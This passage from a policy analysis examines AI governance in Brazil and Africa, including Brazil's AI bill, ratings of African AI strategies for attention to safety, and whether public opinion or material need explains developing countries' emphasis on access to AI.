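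Brazil took similar aims to the BRICS summit it hosted in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. BRICS is a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a separate statement on AI governance, its leaders wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global system, wider access to AI for developing countries, and respect for each country's right to make its own rules. They also asked for fair payment when AI companies use other people's work, and said that governance should reduce potential risks. Brazil guided the drafting as chair, but China, India and Russia had to agree to the text, so it is better evidence of what the group could accept than of Brazil's own priorities.

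### The bill in Brazil's Congress

Support for regulating AI crossed party lines in Brazil's Senate. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, introduced the country's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023. Eduardo Gomes, who steered it through committee, belongs to the Liberal Party, the party of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's main rival in the 2026 election. Congresso em Foco reports that the Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 in a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of individual votes, and that three senators declared their opposition.

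According to Brasil de Fato (2024), the Senate's text sorts AI systems into risk levels based on their effects on human life and fundamental rights, and sets different rules for each level. The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. A system that ranks job applicants would face stricter rules than one that recommends songs, and uses that pose an excessive risk would be banned.

The bill would also make AI developers pay the owners of copyrighted works, according to Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*. Most of the companies that build frontier models are foreign, so this rule would send some of their earnings to Brazilian writers, musicians and publishers. Brazil would get this form of benefit-sharing through its own courts and regulators rather than through international negotiations.

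Some of the bill's language could also apply to catastrophic risk. Senado Federal's *PL 2338/2023* (2023), the version Pacheco introduced, lists among its principles the prevention of "systemic risks" from intended and unintended uses of AI and from unforeseen effects. A regulator could read this as covering loss of control over a powerful model, but the principle alone does not set a test or limit for such a model.

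People often bring more immediate concerns to Brazil's Congress. According to a summary by the lower house, the Câmara dos Deputados, one participant at a hearing raised discrimination against minorities, AI's effect on workers, and data centres' use of water and energy. They also asked whether the data centre jobs would last after construction ended.

Almost two years after the Senate's vote, the bill was still in the lower house in November 2026. The Speaker, Hugo Motta, had planned a vote for 27 May. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the repeated delays to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the October elections. In June Motta said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda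 acordo com Senado*). On 2 December he announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, with the 2027 budget among the main priorities (Grandi, 2026, *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*). That left little time for the AI bill in 2026, and any changes by the deputies would send it back to the Senate.

Brazilian regulators have not waited for Congress. TozziniFreire, a law firm, describes several of their measures:

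- The Federal Council of Medicine has prohibited AI systems from giving diagnoses directly to patients, and doctors keep the final say over treatment.
- Telecommunications companies that use AI must follow eight principles, including non-discrimination and transparency.
- The data protection authority is supervising trials at three companies, one of which works on the security of autonomous AI agents.

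Brazil's electoral court also imposed strict rules on AI for the 2026 campaign, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). In June, a committee of the lower house approved a separate bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions and require audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026).

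### Why Brazil can ask for both

Brazil's requests abroad and its rules at home are compatible because both can serve sovereignty. A government concerned with sovereignty can want both its own supercomputer and strict rules for foreign technology companies. Lula linked regulation to sovereignty after winning re-election in October 2026. Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026) reports that he called for stronger digital regulation after what he described as foreign interference through online platforms, and stressed that Brazil was no one's backyard.

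Baumert (2025), in *Consensus emerges on AI governance as Brazil closes the year*, describes Brazil's AI strategy as a mixture of regulation, new institutions and financial incentives. The regulation is in the Senate's bill. A companion bill, which the government sent to Congress in December 2025, would set up the institutions and put the data protection authority in charge of coordinating AI oversight. The incentives are for data centres, through a programme called Redata.

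Even with strict domestic rules, Brazil might not support international limits on frontier AI. A Brazilian regulator can act against an unfair hiring tool in São Paulo without foreign help or any loss of national control. But a treaty that limited the most capable models would bind Brazil too, and could stop it from building one later. The people involved also differ, since diplomats and the president conduct the international talks, while the main bill came from the Senate.

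Brazil's government emphasizes access to AI internationally, but it does not want weak rules. The BRICS statement leaves out most of Brazil's domestic debate about AI's harms. That debate is consistent with public opinion, since Brazilians are about as worried about AI as Americans in Pew's interviews.

### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The African Union (AU) published its Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, after its Executive Council endorsed it in Ghana. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional agreement later. The strategy's five areas of work are risk reduction, AI's benefits for development, African skills and infrastructure, cooperation between governments and industry, and cooperation between countries.

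The AU sorts AI risks by what they damage, under four headings: the environment, AI systems, society and African values. Brazil's Senate and the European Union sort AI systems by how dangerous they are, which leads more directly to law because a legislature can ban the most dangerous category and require inspections for the next. An official using the AU's headings still has to decide how much harm is too much. But the headings reflect African experience. Okolo and Raji link the environmental category to pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, much of it caused by companies from rich countries.

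The strategy encourages investment in AI, but as guidance it can't commit any government to spending money. African governments were more ambitious at a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, in April 2025, where dozens of them proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund in the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The money would come from public, private and philanthropic sources. The proposed fund is twenty times the size of the one Guterres proposed for developing countries as a whole. However, the $60 billion was a target, and the declaration did not oblige any government to contribute.

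The Kigali declaration is less specific about risk than about money. Its signatories wanted Africa to become a world leader in ethical, trustworthy and inclusive AI adoption, and supported responsible design and use. These aims mostly concern how Africans will use AI, and only indirectly what frontier developers in other countries build.

Binding national rules are still rare. In December 2024, a group of AI bills passed second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives. One would require risk assessments and set penalties, but Okolo and Raji point out that it doesn't divide risks into levels and lacks detailed technical requirements. A Kenyan bill from 2023 would introduce licences for robotics and AI. Critics say it is too narrow, lacks effective enforcement and could hold back innovation.

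### Rating speeches and strategies

African governments differ a good deal in how much they say about AI's risks. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) compared 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements that ten governments and the AU issued between 2023 and 2026. They also examined AI strategies or policy frameworks from thirteen countries and the AU. The collection was too small and varied for software to sort reliably by topic, so they read each document in full and rated it by hand.

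They rated the strategies in four ways:

- **Tone** is "enthusiastic" if a strategy presents AI mainly as an opportunity, "instrumental" if AI is a development tool that needs managing, and "cautious" if AI calls for restraint.
- **Development emphasis** measures how strongly a strategy presents AI as a way to transform the economy and public services.
- **Safety** measures how prominent risk and governance are.
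- **Framework depth** measures how specific a strategy is about institutions, monitoring and enforcement.

The study sorts governments into three groups based on their speeches and statements. "Development champions" talk about growth and say little about risk, "governance advocates" emphasise ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers" combine ambitious development goals with substantial discussion of risk.

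| Government | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Cautious | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
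| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | Not covered | |
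| Benin | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | Not covered | |
| Uganda | Not covered | Not covered | Low | Development champion |

All fourteen strategies received a "high" rating for development. Nigeria's government, for example, links AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda's government wants the country to be Africa's AI hub. The speeches were also rated "high", except Morocco's, which was rated "medium".

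The safety ratings vary much more. Six of the fourteen strategies were rated low, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's were rated high. Nigeria's strategy contains a formal method for assessing and categorising risks. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Morocco has emphasised the risks of advanced AI more than any other African country.

Enthusiastic governments tended to give safety less attention. Three of the four strategies with an enthusiastic tone were rated low on safety, compared with three of the eight instrumental ones and neither of the two cautious ones. But the researchers assigned both ratings themselves, so a document's upbeat tone may have led them to rate it lower on safety. The tone ratings also describe governments' enthusiasm, which may have little to do with their citizens' enthusiasm.

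Ten of the governments (counting the AU as one) have ratings for both strategy and speeches. For Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia, safety was less prominent in the speeches than in the strategy. It was more prominent in the speeches only for South Africa. Experts often help to draft strategies, while leaders choose what to tell an audience, so the speeches may be closer to what politicians care about. Ethiopia had the widest difference. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," expressing a fear of missing out on the technology.

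### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety covers near-term harms from AI systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, biased decisions and cybercrime. A national government can address many of these through its own laws and by pressuring companies. "Structural" safety covers slower, more diffuse dangers that may grow as AI becomes more capable and that no country can deal with alone. These include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, weaker democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

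When African governments discussed AI safety, they focused overwhelmingly on immediate risks, especially disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Part of the reason is political, since these harms have identifiable victims who can complain, and deepfakes often target politicians themselves. It is also harder to draft legislation in response to warnings that power over AI is becoming concentrated abroad.

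The line between the two kinds of risk isn't always clear. Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of online platforms as problems, and both seem to be about the concentration of power and dependence on foreign technology. The Kenyan example supports Iluobe and Selvan's finding that governments give structural risks little attention, rather than their stronger conclusion at one point that governments seemingly give them none. The AU also uses "structural" differently, for problems such as unemployment and unequal access to AI.

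Structural safety differs from protection against catastrophic risk. It includes loss of control, but also slower political changes that might never cause a catastrophe. The examples of either kind don't include the use of AI to make biological weapons, which is central to most discussions of catastrophic risk. A government can therefore get a high safety rating without having said anything about such dangers.

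The sample is also small, with thirty-five statements, or about three per government. The researchers included only statements mainly about AI, and left some out because of language and translation difficulties. They don't report whether two people would give the same document the same rating, and small differences between countries may mean nothing.

Governments can also do less than their official documents say they will. Thirteen of the fourteen strategies were rated "substantive" for framework depth, yet Iluobe and Selvan think governments probably lack the capacity to do everything the strategies say about safety. They add that most African states have no AI strategy, and infer that attention to safety is probably even lower across the continent as a whole. That is plausible, but a government that has published nothing about AI also hasn't said that it puts development first.

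### Is this a lack of concern for safety?

Whether African governments neglect AI safety depends on what counts as safety, and one view is that they reasonably define it differently. After Kenya's disputed 2007 election, ethnic violence killed more than a thousand people. Iluobe and Selvan note that altered audio clips and automated accounts helped inflame ethnic tensions during the country's 2022 elections. An official in Nairobi who worries more about fake recordings than about a runaway AI system may well be trying to prevent more deaths.

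On this view, the narrow meaning of "AI safety" reflects the concerns of the countries that build the technology. Research cited by Iluobe and Selvan found that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African conditions. It also makes sense, on this view, that the AU lists unequal access as a risk, because a patient can die when a clinic lacks a diagnostic tool as well as when the tool is wrong.

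The opposing view accepts that these harms are serious but holds that a government can focus on all of them and still leave its people exposed to other dangers. An audit for bias won't reveal whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and an engineered epidemic could do the most damage where hospitals are scarce. Countries that build no frontier models therefore still have a stake in how others build them.

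Iluobe and Selvan lean towards this second view, although they say neither kind of safety matters more. They argue that a few countries are setting the rules for advanced AI now, and that African governments will have fewer options if they wait. They also consider the trade-off between innovation and safety largely artificial. That may be true of better testing before a hospital buys a system, but it is less convincing for limits on frontier AI that might delay cheaper or more capable models.

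Brazil and African governments care about AI safety. They have named real harms, and Brazil's regulators have begun to act on some of them. But they pay little attention to catastrophic risk, and defining safety differently doesn't remove the dangers that their definition omits. This isn't unique to Africa or Brazil, since every member of the European Union endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that left out catastrophic risk.

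Some measures against everyday harms would also help with more extreme ones. An AI incident reporting system could record a biased loan decision or an agent that ignored its instructions, and a regulator with the power to suspend an unfair system might use the same power on a dangerous one. Other measures, such as copyright payments, would do nothing about loss of control. A regulator who can make a foreign company explain a loan refusal would still need trained staff, and probably help from other countries, to judge whether the company's newest model could help someone build a weapon.

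## Does public enthusiasm shape these positions?

Diplomats who draft UN statements on AI rarely hear from the public directly. If public enthusiasm affects those statements, it probably does so through ministers who worry about elections, parliaments that have to approve agreements, or interest groups that could block them. Political scientists have studied these routes for decades, mostly in the United States and mostly for decisions about war and trade. Their work suggests that voters in developing countries are unlikely to be pushing their governments to ask for access to AI, although they may leave their governments free to ask for it.

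### Voters and elections

Aldrich, Gelpi and colleagues (2006), in *Foreign Policy and the Electoral Connection*, reviewed more than 50 years of American research and named three conditions for opinion about foreign policy to affect an election:

- People have coherent views on the subject.
- Those views come to mind when people vote.
- The main candidates offer clearly different policies.

American voters can meet all three when events and candidates draw attention to foreign policy. The review also describes work by Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro, who compared answers to hundreds of repeated poll questions from 1935 to 1982 and found that policy regularly changed after world events changed American opinion. So public opinion can influence foreign policy through elections, at least in a rich democracy and on subjects as prominent as the Vietnam War.

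AI diplomacy is much less prominent. In Kenya, Poushter and colleagues found that 49% of adults had heard nothing about AI, 36% had heard a little and 12% a lot. In Indonesia, 43% had heard nothing. Across the 25 countries in the survey, the correlation between income per head and the share who had heard a lot was 0.81, so awareness tends to be lowest in the poorer countries the claim is about. Someone who has heard a little about AI can have feelings about it but is unlikely to have a view on whether her government should ask the UN for computing power before it asks for safety tests.

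Even voters who know about an issue often don't know what their politicians have done about it. In *Trade Policy is Back in the News*, Guisinger (2021) describes her finding that fewer than a third of American voters could identify their representative's position on a trade agreement between the United States and Central American countries. Voters whose representative agreed with them were not meaningfully more likely to support that representative. The campaign group Public Citizen later found that more than 40% of the members of Congress who had campaigned against free trade had voted for it more often than not. Americans had argued about trade and jobs for years by then, so it would be surprising if voters in Lagos or Jakarta followed their delegations to the Global Dialogue more closely.

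Candidates may not offer voters a choice on AI either. The main AI bill in Brazil's Senate had support across party lines, so a Brazilian who wanted stricter rules had little reason to prefer one side over the other.

### Leaders who think ahead

A leader may also respond to voters who are not paying attention, because a rival or a newspaper could tell them about a decision later. Suppose a minister signs a treaty that delays her country's access to medical AI. Voters may not notice at the time, but her opponents could use it against her at the next election. Public opinion can therefore influence her even if voters don't follow AI policy, as long as she believes they could become angry and has some idea of what would anger them.

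There is good experimental evidence that politicians consider public opinion when they think about war. Researchers described a hypothetical crisis to members of the Israeli parliament and randomly varied the information they gave about public opinion. Members were more willing to use force when told the public favoured it, and they believed that going against the public would hurt them politically.

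However, few decisions are as visible as the use of force, and members of parliament can lose their seats. Civil servants and diplomats who never face voters do much of the work on AI positions. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, notes that most research on public opinion and foreign policy has overlooked unelected officials, so there is less evidence on how they respond to public opinion.

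Ministers who anticipate public reaction don't always push for access to AI, because they could just as easily fear the anger of people who lose their jobs to it. African governments' attention to disinformation and job losses may be an example, since Iluobe and Selvan note that such near-term harms generate political pressure at home.

### Agreements that have to survive at home

Putnam (1988) compared international negotiation to a game that leaders play at two tables. At the international table (Level I), they bargain with other governments. At the domestic table (Level II), people whose cooperation they need decide whether to accept the result. Putnam calls the agreements that the domestic side would accept its "win-set". Two governments can make a lasting agreement only if it lies in both win-sets, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely.

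Suppose governments are negotiating over how many months a company must test a frontier model before releasing it. If a cautious country's parliament insists on at least six months and a hopeful country's public would tolerate at most three, no treaty is possible. If rich countries also offered cheap computing power, the hopeful public might tolerate eight months, and both sides could accept any period from six to eight months.

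Putnam used "ratification" broadly, for any domestic process an agreement must get through. Parliament may vote, but ministries, companies or trade unions can also defeat an agreement by refusing to carry it out. In one of his examples, a debtor country's unions won't cooperate with the austerity programme their government negotiated with the International Monetary Fund.

Public opinion can shape a government's position in this way only when an agreement would impose obligations on people at home. So far, developing countries have mostly endorsed voluntary declarations and UN resolutions that impose none, and almost any public would accept those. Putnam's model therefore explains little about the positions governments have taken. It could be much more relevant to a binding treaty on frontier AI, since an enthusiastic public might reject limits that a worried one would welcome.

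A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that would win approval at home, can also help a government in bargaining. An Indian negotiator could tell richer countries that people at home would never accept limits on AI without guaranteed access to it. Governments therefore have a reason to exaggerate their citizens' enthusiasm, so such statements would be weak evidence of public pressure.

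### A public that leaves diplomats alone

Political scientists call it a "permissive consensus" when a public is favourable or indifferent enough to leave its leaders free to act. The phrase is best known from studies of early European integration, which governments pursued for years while most voters took little interest. The idea closely matches the weaker claim that optimism leaves governments free to put access first.

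A permissive consensus requires only low salience and no strong opposition, so it can exist even where low awareness of AI makes electoral pressure unlikely. High trust also helps. In Pew's survey, 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their country to regulate AI effectively, and another 19% had some. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2025* (2025), which used a somewhat different question, 65% of urban Indian respondents trusted the government to regulate AI responsibly. Either way, few Indians seem likely to object to what their diplomats say about AI.

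But an inattentive public also leaves a government free to put safety first. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal for control of frontier AI, although many people in both countries had heard nothing about AI. A permissive consensus can explain why governments face little resistance when they ask for access, but not why they ask for it.

Governments' freedom to set AI policy with little public resistance is not permanent. In 2005, French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed constitution for the European Union after decades of mostly going along with their governments on European integration. Widespread job losses or a serious accident could provoke similar opposition to governments' AI policies.

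### Do people take their views from governments and companies?

Governments can also influence public opinion. When ministers praise AI and companies advertise it, people who know little about it can adopt the same attitude, which political scientists call cue-taking. This would produce the same match between hopeful publics and hopeful governments, but public opinion would be a result of the government's position rather than its cause.

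The research on cues that Aldrich and colleagues review is mostly about Americans' willingness to accept military deaths. One school holds that the public follows its own country's leaders. When they agree about a war, support survives heavy losses, and when they disagree, even a few deaths can destroy it. Other researchers think people look to foreign governments or judge a war by whether it is likely to succeed. If the first school is right, AI polls may reflect leaders' views rather than give them a mandate. All fourteen African AI strategies that Iluobe and Selvan examined heavily emphasize development, so citizens in those countries may hear little disagreement about it.

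Some answers about AI seem to depend on what people think of those in power. In March 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. People who liked the EU, the United States or China in general were also more likely to trust it to regulate AI. Most respondents can't have studied these powers' AI policies, so their answers probably depended largely on their general opinion of each power. But these results measure trust in regulators, and people's hopes for the technology itself may have other origins.

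The public could also take cues from companies. According to Ipsos, 45% of urban Indians in 2025 trusted companies that used AI to write product reviews, compared with 29% of people worldwide. Iluobe and Selvan cite research that found large technology firms also influence which issues policymakers prioritize. If companies persuade both the public and its ministers, the two will agree even if neither influences the other.

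India's 2026 survey results show how hard it is to tell whether public opinion shapes government positions or the reverse. Ipsos' *AI Monitor* (2026) reports that 79% of Indian respondents found AI products exciting, up from 65% a year earlier. The head of Ipsos India said the results aligned closely with the vision the government had set out at its AI Impact Summit. But Ipsos interviewed people between 20 March and 3 April, about a month after the summit, so their answers could not have influenced it, while weeks of publicity about the summit could have influenced their answers. Ipsos also switched to online interviews that year, which may explain much of the rise, so the results aren't good evidence that the government shaped public opinion either.

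There is also some evidence against cue-taking as the main explanation. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of 24 national samples, found that general optimism about science and technology was the clearest predictor of a favourable view of AI. This optimism probably existed before most governments had an AI strategy. Ministers who grew up with it could share their citizens' hopes without having created them or responded to them. However, the optimism may not cause the favourable views, and governments may have encouraged faith in technology for decades.

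Low awareness limits cue-taking as well. A government can't have taught people to be enthusiastic about something they have never heard of.

### Seven countries compared

If public opinion drives positions, governments with more worried publics should give more weight to risk, and those with less worried publics should press harder for access. The table applies this test to seven countries. The percentages come from Pew's 2025 survey, which did not cover China. For comparison, a median of about 36% of people in the richer countries were mainly concerned.

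| Country | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Government's position in international talks | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 19% | 16% | Access and national control first | Yes |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | Access first, with a warning against "paranoia" | Yes |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | A stake in the rules, but its president signed the appeal to control frontier AI | Partly |
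| Kenya | 31% | 17% | Negotiated for the G77, which put capacity-building first, but its president signed the appeal | Partly |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | Endorsed both the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations | Unclear |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | Access and sovereignty first | No |
| China | No Pew figure (85% saw more benefits than drawbacks in the 2026 Ipsos survey) | No Pew figure | Capacity-building first at the UN | Yes |

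India, Nigeria and China fit the claim, but India and Nigeria do so because few people are worried, not because many are excited.

Public opinion in Kenya and Nigeria differs less than it appears to in the table, because 20% of Nigerians didn't answer, compared with about 10% of Kenyans. Among people who did answer, 30% of Nigerians and 34% of Kenyans were mainly concerned. That four-point gap can hardly explain why Kenya's president signed the appeal while Nigeria's vice-president warned against paranoia.

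Iluobe and Selvan described the tone of Nigeria's speeches as partly enthusiastic, Kenya's as instrumental and South Africa's as mixed, and they rated safety as less prominent in Nigeria's than in the other two. This gives the claim a little more support, because Nigeria had both the least worried public and the most upbeat government. But with only three countries, the same one would rank first on both measures about one time in three even if they were unrelated.

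Brazil is the hardest case for the claim that public enthusiasm shapes governments' positions, because its government puts access first even though one survey found its public worried about AI. In Ipsos's survey, however, most Brazilian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. If a country's fit with the claim depends on which poll is used, comparing public opinion with government positions can't be a strong test.

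A better defence is that Brazilian politicians respond to public worry about AI in domestic policy, where voters can see the results. Worry about AI rose sharply in Brazil between 2022 and 2024, and the Senate approved its AI bill at the end of that period, although the bill dates from 2023. If this is right, public concern affects Brazil's laws but has little effect on its diplomacy, so the claim about international positions still fails for Brazil.

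The United States is similar. Its public is about as worried as Brazil's, and its government has led resistance to global AI rules. Public worry is evidently not enough to make a government put risk first.

### When opinion changes

Comparing one country over time avoids some of these problems, because its history, income and political system change slowly. Stanford HAI reports a sharp rise in nervousness in India in 2025, which allows such a comparison. If the strong version of the claim were true, the Indian government should then have begun to talk more about risk. It spent the following months preparing a summit whose declaration did not contain the word "risk".

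Defenders of the claim that public enthusiasm shapes these positions can reply that policy often lags behind opinion, and that less than a year separated the 2025 survey from the summit. They can also say that people who were nervous about AI products didn't necessarily want a different foreign policy. Finally, most urban Indians were also excited about those products, so a minister who read the poll could have found support for almost any position. But this last reply also weakens the claim, because a public with such mixed feelings gives its government very little direction.

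The rise in nervousness is hard to reconcile with the cue-taking explanation too, because many urban Indians became more anxious about AI while their leaders were consistently upbeat about it.

France and Britain fit the claim better. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of people who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 10 points in France and 5 in Britain. In 2025 both governments moved away from safety as a theme, France at the Paris summit and Britain when it renamed its AI institute. But Ipsos ran its 2025 survey after the summit, so some of the French increase may have come too late to influence France's position there. People in both countries also remained less positive about AI than people in many Asian and Latin American countries.

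### Elected and unelected governments

Governments that don't depend on competitive elections make similar requests. China, which has no such elections at national level, proposed the UN resolution that deals most directly with capacity-building. Its position suggests that a government can put access first without electoral pressure.

Ghana and Rwanda offer a closer comparison. In 2024, Ghana's opposition won the presidency, while Rwanda's President Paul Kagame officially won 99% of the vote. Yet Iluobe and Selvan gave the two governments identical ratings for their emphasis on development and the prominence of safety, in both their strategies and their speeches. The only difference was Ghana's more enthusiastic tone. The risk of losing an election doesn't seem to produce this combination of priorities.

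An unelected government may still pay attention to public opinion, perhaps because it fears protest or wants people to adopt a new technology. Putnam noted that ratification need not be democratic, citing the Japanese military's special role in approving a naval treaty in 1930. Two governments can also reach the same position for different reasons, such as voter demand in one and a planning ministry's preference in the other. These cases show that elections are not necessary for an access agenda, but they can't rule out that public opinion has influence in Ghana, Brazil or India.

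### What evidence could settle the question?

Studies that measure the effect of public opinion on a developing country's AI diplomacy are hard to find. Lundgren and Tallberg come closest, because they compare what citizens want with what the major powers do. They conclude that American policy, which emphasizes innovation, industry leadership and national flexibility, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans expect federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, while 27% expect it to go too far. Nearly half of Americans have heard a lot about AI, and Americans can vote their government out. If opinion has so little effect there, a strong effect would be surprising in countries where far fewer people follow the subject. But the mismatch doesn't show that opinion has little effect, since American policy might be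 even less cautious if the public were less worried.

Officials who justify their positions with polls are equally hard to find. In India, the technology official S. Krishnan discussed a poll after an interviewer brought it up. Narendra Modi presented Indians' enthusiasm for AI mainly as an attraction for investors. Officials may read polls privately, so their silence doesn't prove that public opinion has no influence.

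Seven countries are too few to show whether public enthusiasm shapes these positions. A correlation between opinion and position would have to be above about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.2 for 100 countries. Income, the size of the local AI industry and dependence on foreign technology could each affect both opinion and policy, and their effects can't be separated with only seven cases. The governments also don't set their positions independently. Six belong to the G77, and China, the seventh, negotiates alongside it, so their positions partly reflect bargains within the bloc.

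Researchers could get better data if Gallup's World Poll repeats its questions about AI. They could then rate each government's speeches over the same years and see whether positions change after opinion does. The surveys would also need to measure how much people care about AI as a political issue, for example by asking them to name the most important problems facing their country, or whether a party's AI policy could change their vote.

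Experiments could test whether public opinion shapes government positions or the reverse. Researchers could show diplomats and technology officials different poll results at random, as in the Israeli study, and ask which position they would recommend. They could also tell some citizens that their president supports limits on frontier AI, tell others that the president opposes them, and compare the two groups' views. The instructions that foreign ministries send to their delegations would reveal more, if governments ever release them, because they might show whether anyone mentioned the public.

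## What else explains the emphasis on access?

Governments ask for access to AI whether their publics are hopeful, worried or barely polled, so something other than public enthusiasm must explain much of the emphasis on access. The main candidates are material need, diplomatic habit, fear of dependence on foreign suppliers, competing offers from China and the United States, pressure from companies, and a shortage of specialists in government. These explanations overlap in practice, but each predicts something that public enthusiasm does not.

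### What these countries lack

The simplest explanation is that governments ask for what their countries lack. Developing countries use a lot of AI built elsewhere. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

Countries in the Global South own very little of the hardware behind AI services. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries, including rich ones in Europe, the Gulf and East Asia, share the remaining 18% or so.

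Current building plans would do little to change this. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) compares countries by the electrical power of their AI data centres. Under companies' published plans, the American share would rise from 67% in 2024 to 73% in 2030, and the ten largest national markets would hold 93%. All other countries together would have about 3.4 gigawatts, roughly a third of what the United States already had in 2024. These estimates omit any plans that companies or governments keep secret, so they may understate China's share.

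Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with 4,438 in the United States, according to a count that Cai and Guan (2026) cite in *The Differentiated Global South*. Many data centres only store files or run websites, so the comparison is a rough guide to AI capacity. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) puts 64 of the continent's centres in South Africa and reports that African companies and researchers have had to rent computing power in Europe or the United States. Daily blackouts in much of West and Central Africa discourage companies from building data centres there.

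Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that researchers and developers in all of Africa have fewer than 1,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). Stanford HAI puts the world's total at the equivalent of 17.1 million high-end Nvidia chips. The two figures measure slightly different things, but that difference can't plausibly account for the gap.

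A minister in a country with little computing power has an obvious reason to ask for more. She also has little direct influence over frontier AI because, as Chesterman points out, a few private companies make many of the decisions about what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards. She may conclude that her delegation's limited time is better spent on access than on companies she can't regulate.

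But a lack of influence doesn't explain silence about danger. Small island states produce almost none of the world's greenhouse gases, yet they have campaigned for decades for strict limits on everyone's emissions. Finland builds no frontier models either, but its president launched the appeal for control of them. Unlike Bangladesh, Finland already has plenty of computing power and the money to buy AI services, so unmet need explains the emphasis on access better than a lack of influence does.

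If need explains the emphasis on access, a government's demands should change as its country builds an AI industry, even if public opinion stays the same. The speeches of September 2026 fit this prediction. Bangladesh asked for technology, while India, which has a growing industry, offered it to other developing countries. Without polls from Bangladesh, though, the comparison can't rule out public enthusiasm as an explanation.

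Governments can also ask for the wrong remedy to a real need. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, used a trade model of 85 countries to test whether developing countries with cheap electricity could export computing power. Several could produce it cheaply, but few could compete. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. Unstable regulation, expensive finance or customers' distrust can easily cancel that advantage. A government that hopes to sell computing power may therefore benefit more from a trustworthy regulator, which other countries cannot simply provide, than from a subsidised data centre.

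### The Fudan typology

Cai and Guan propose a general theory of how developing countries' material position shapes their approach to AI governance. They published it for the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where China also launched a new international AI organization. They assess each country's capability in five areas: infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and institutions. They then infer its priorities from its AI strategy, draft laws, budget and international partnerships, and use capability and priorities together to sort countries into four types.

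| Type | Examples | Main priority |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African Union members | Using AI for development |
| Rule-balancing | ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states | Adopting outside rules on safety and compliance |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | Control over technology and regulation |
| External-embedding | Pacific island and Caribbean states | Working through regional and international bodies |

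Cai and Guan consider capability the main explanation because it determines which choices are feasible, while ideology and preference influence which of those choices a government makes. The speeches by India and Barbados in September 2026 fit Cai and Guan's types.

African countries fit less well, because a type that covers most of a continent hides differences such as the one between Morocco's caution and Côte d'Ivoire's enthusiasm. ASEAN has a similar problem, because it includes both Singapore and Laos, which have very different capabilities.

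The typology also can't prove that capability shapes priorities, because Cai and Guan use priorities to sort the countries. Testing their theory would require measuring capability alone and checking how well it predicts what governments ask for. Adding public opinion to the same test would show which of the two is the better predictor.

Cai and Guan don't expect the Global South to act as a third power alongside the United States and China, because its countries' needs differ too much. They think looser cooperation is more likely, on subjects such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. These are all access issues, and countries can cooperate on them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

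### Fifty years of asking for technology

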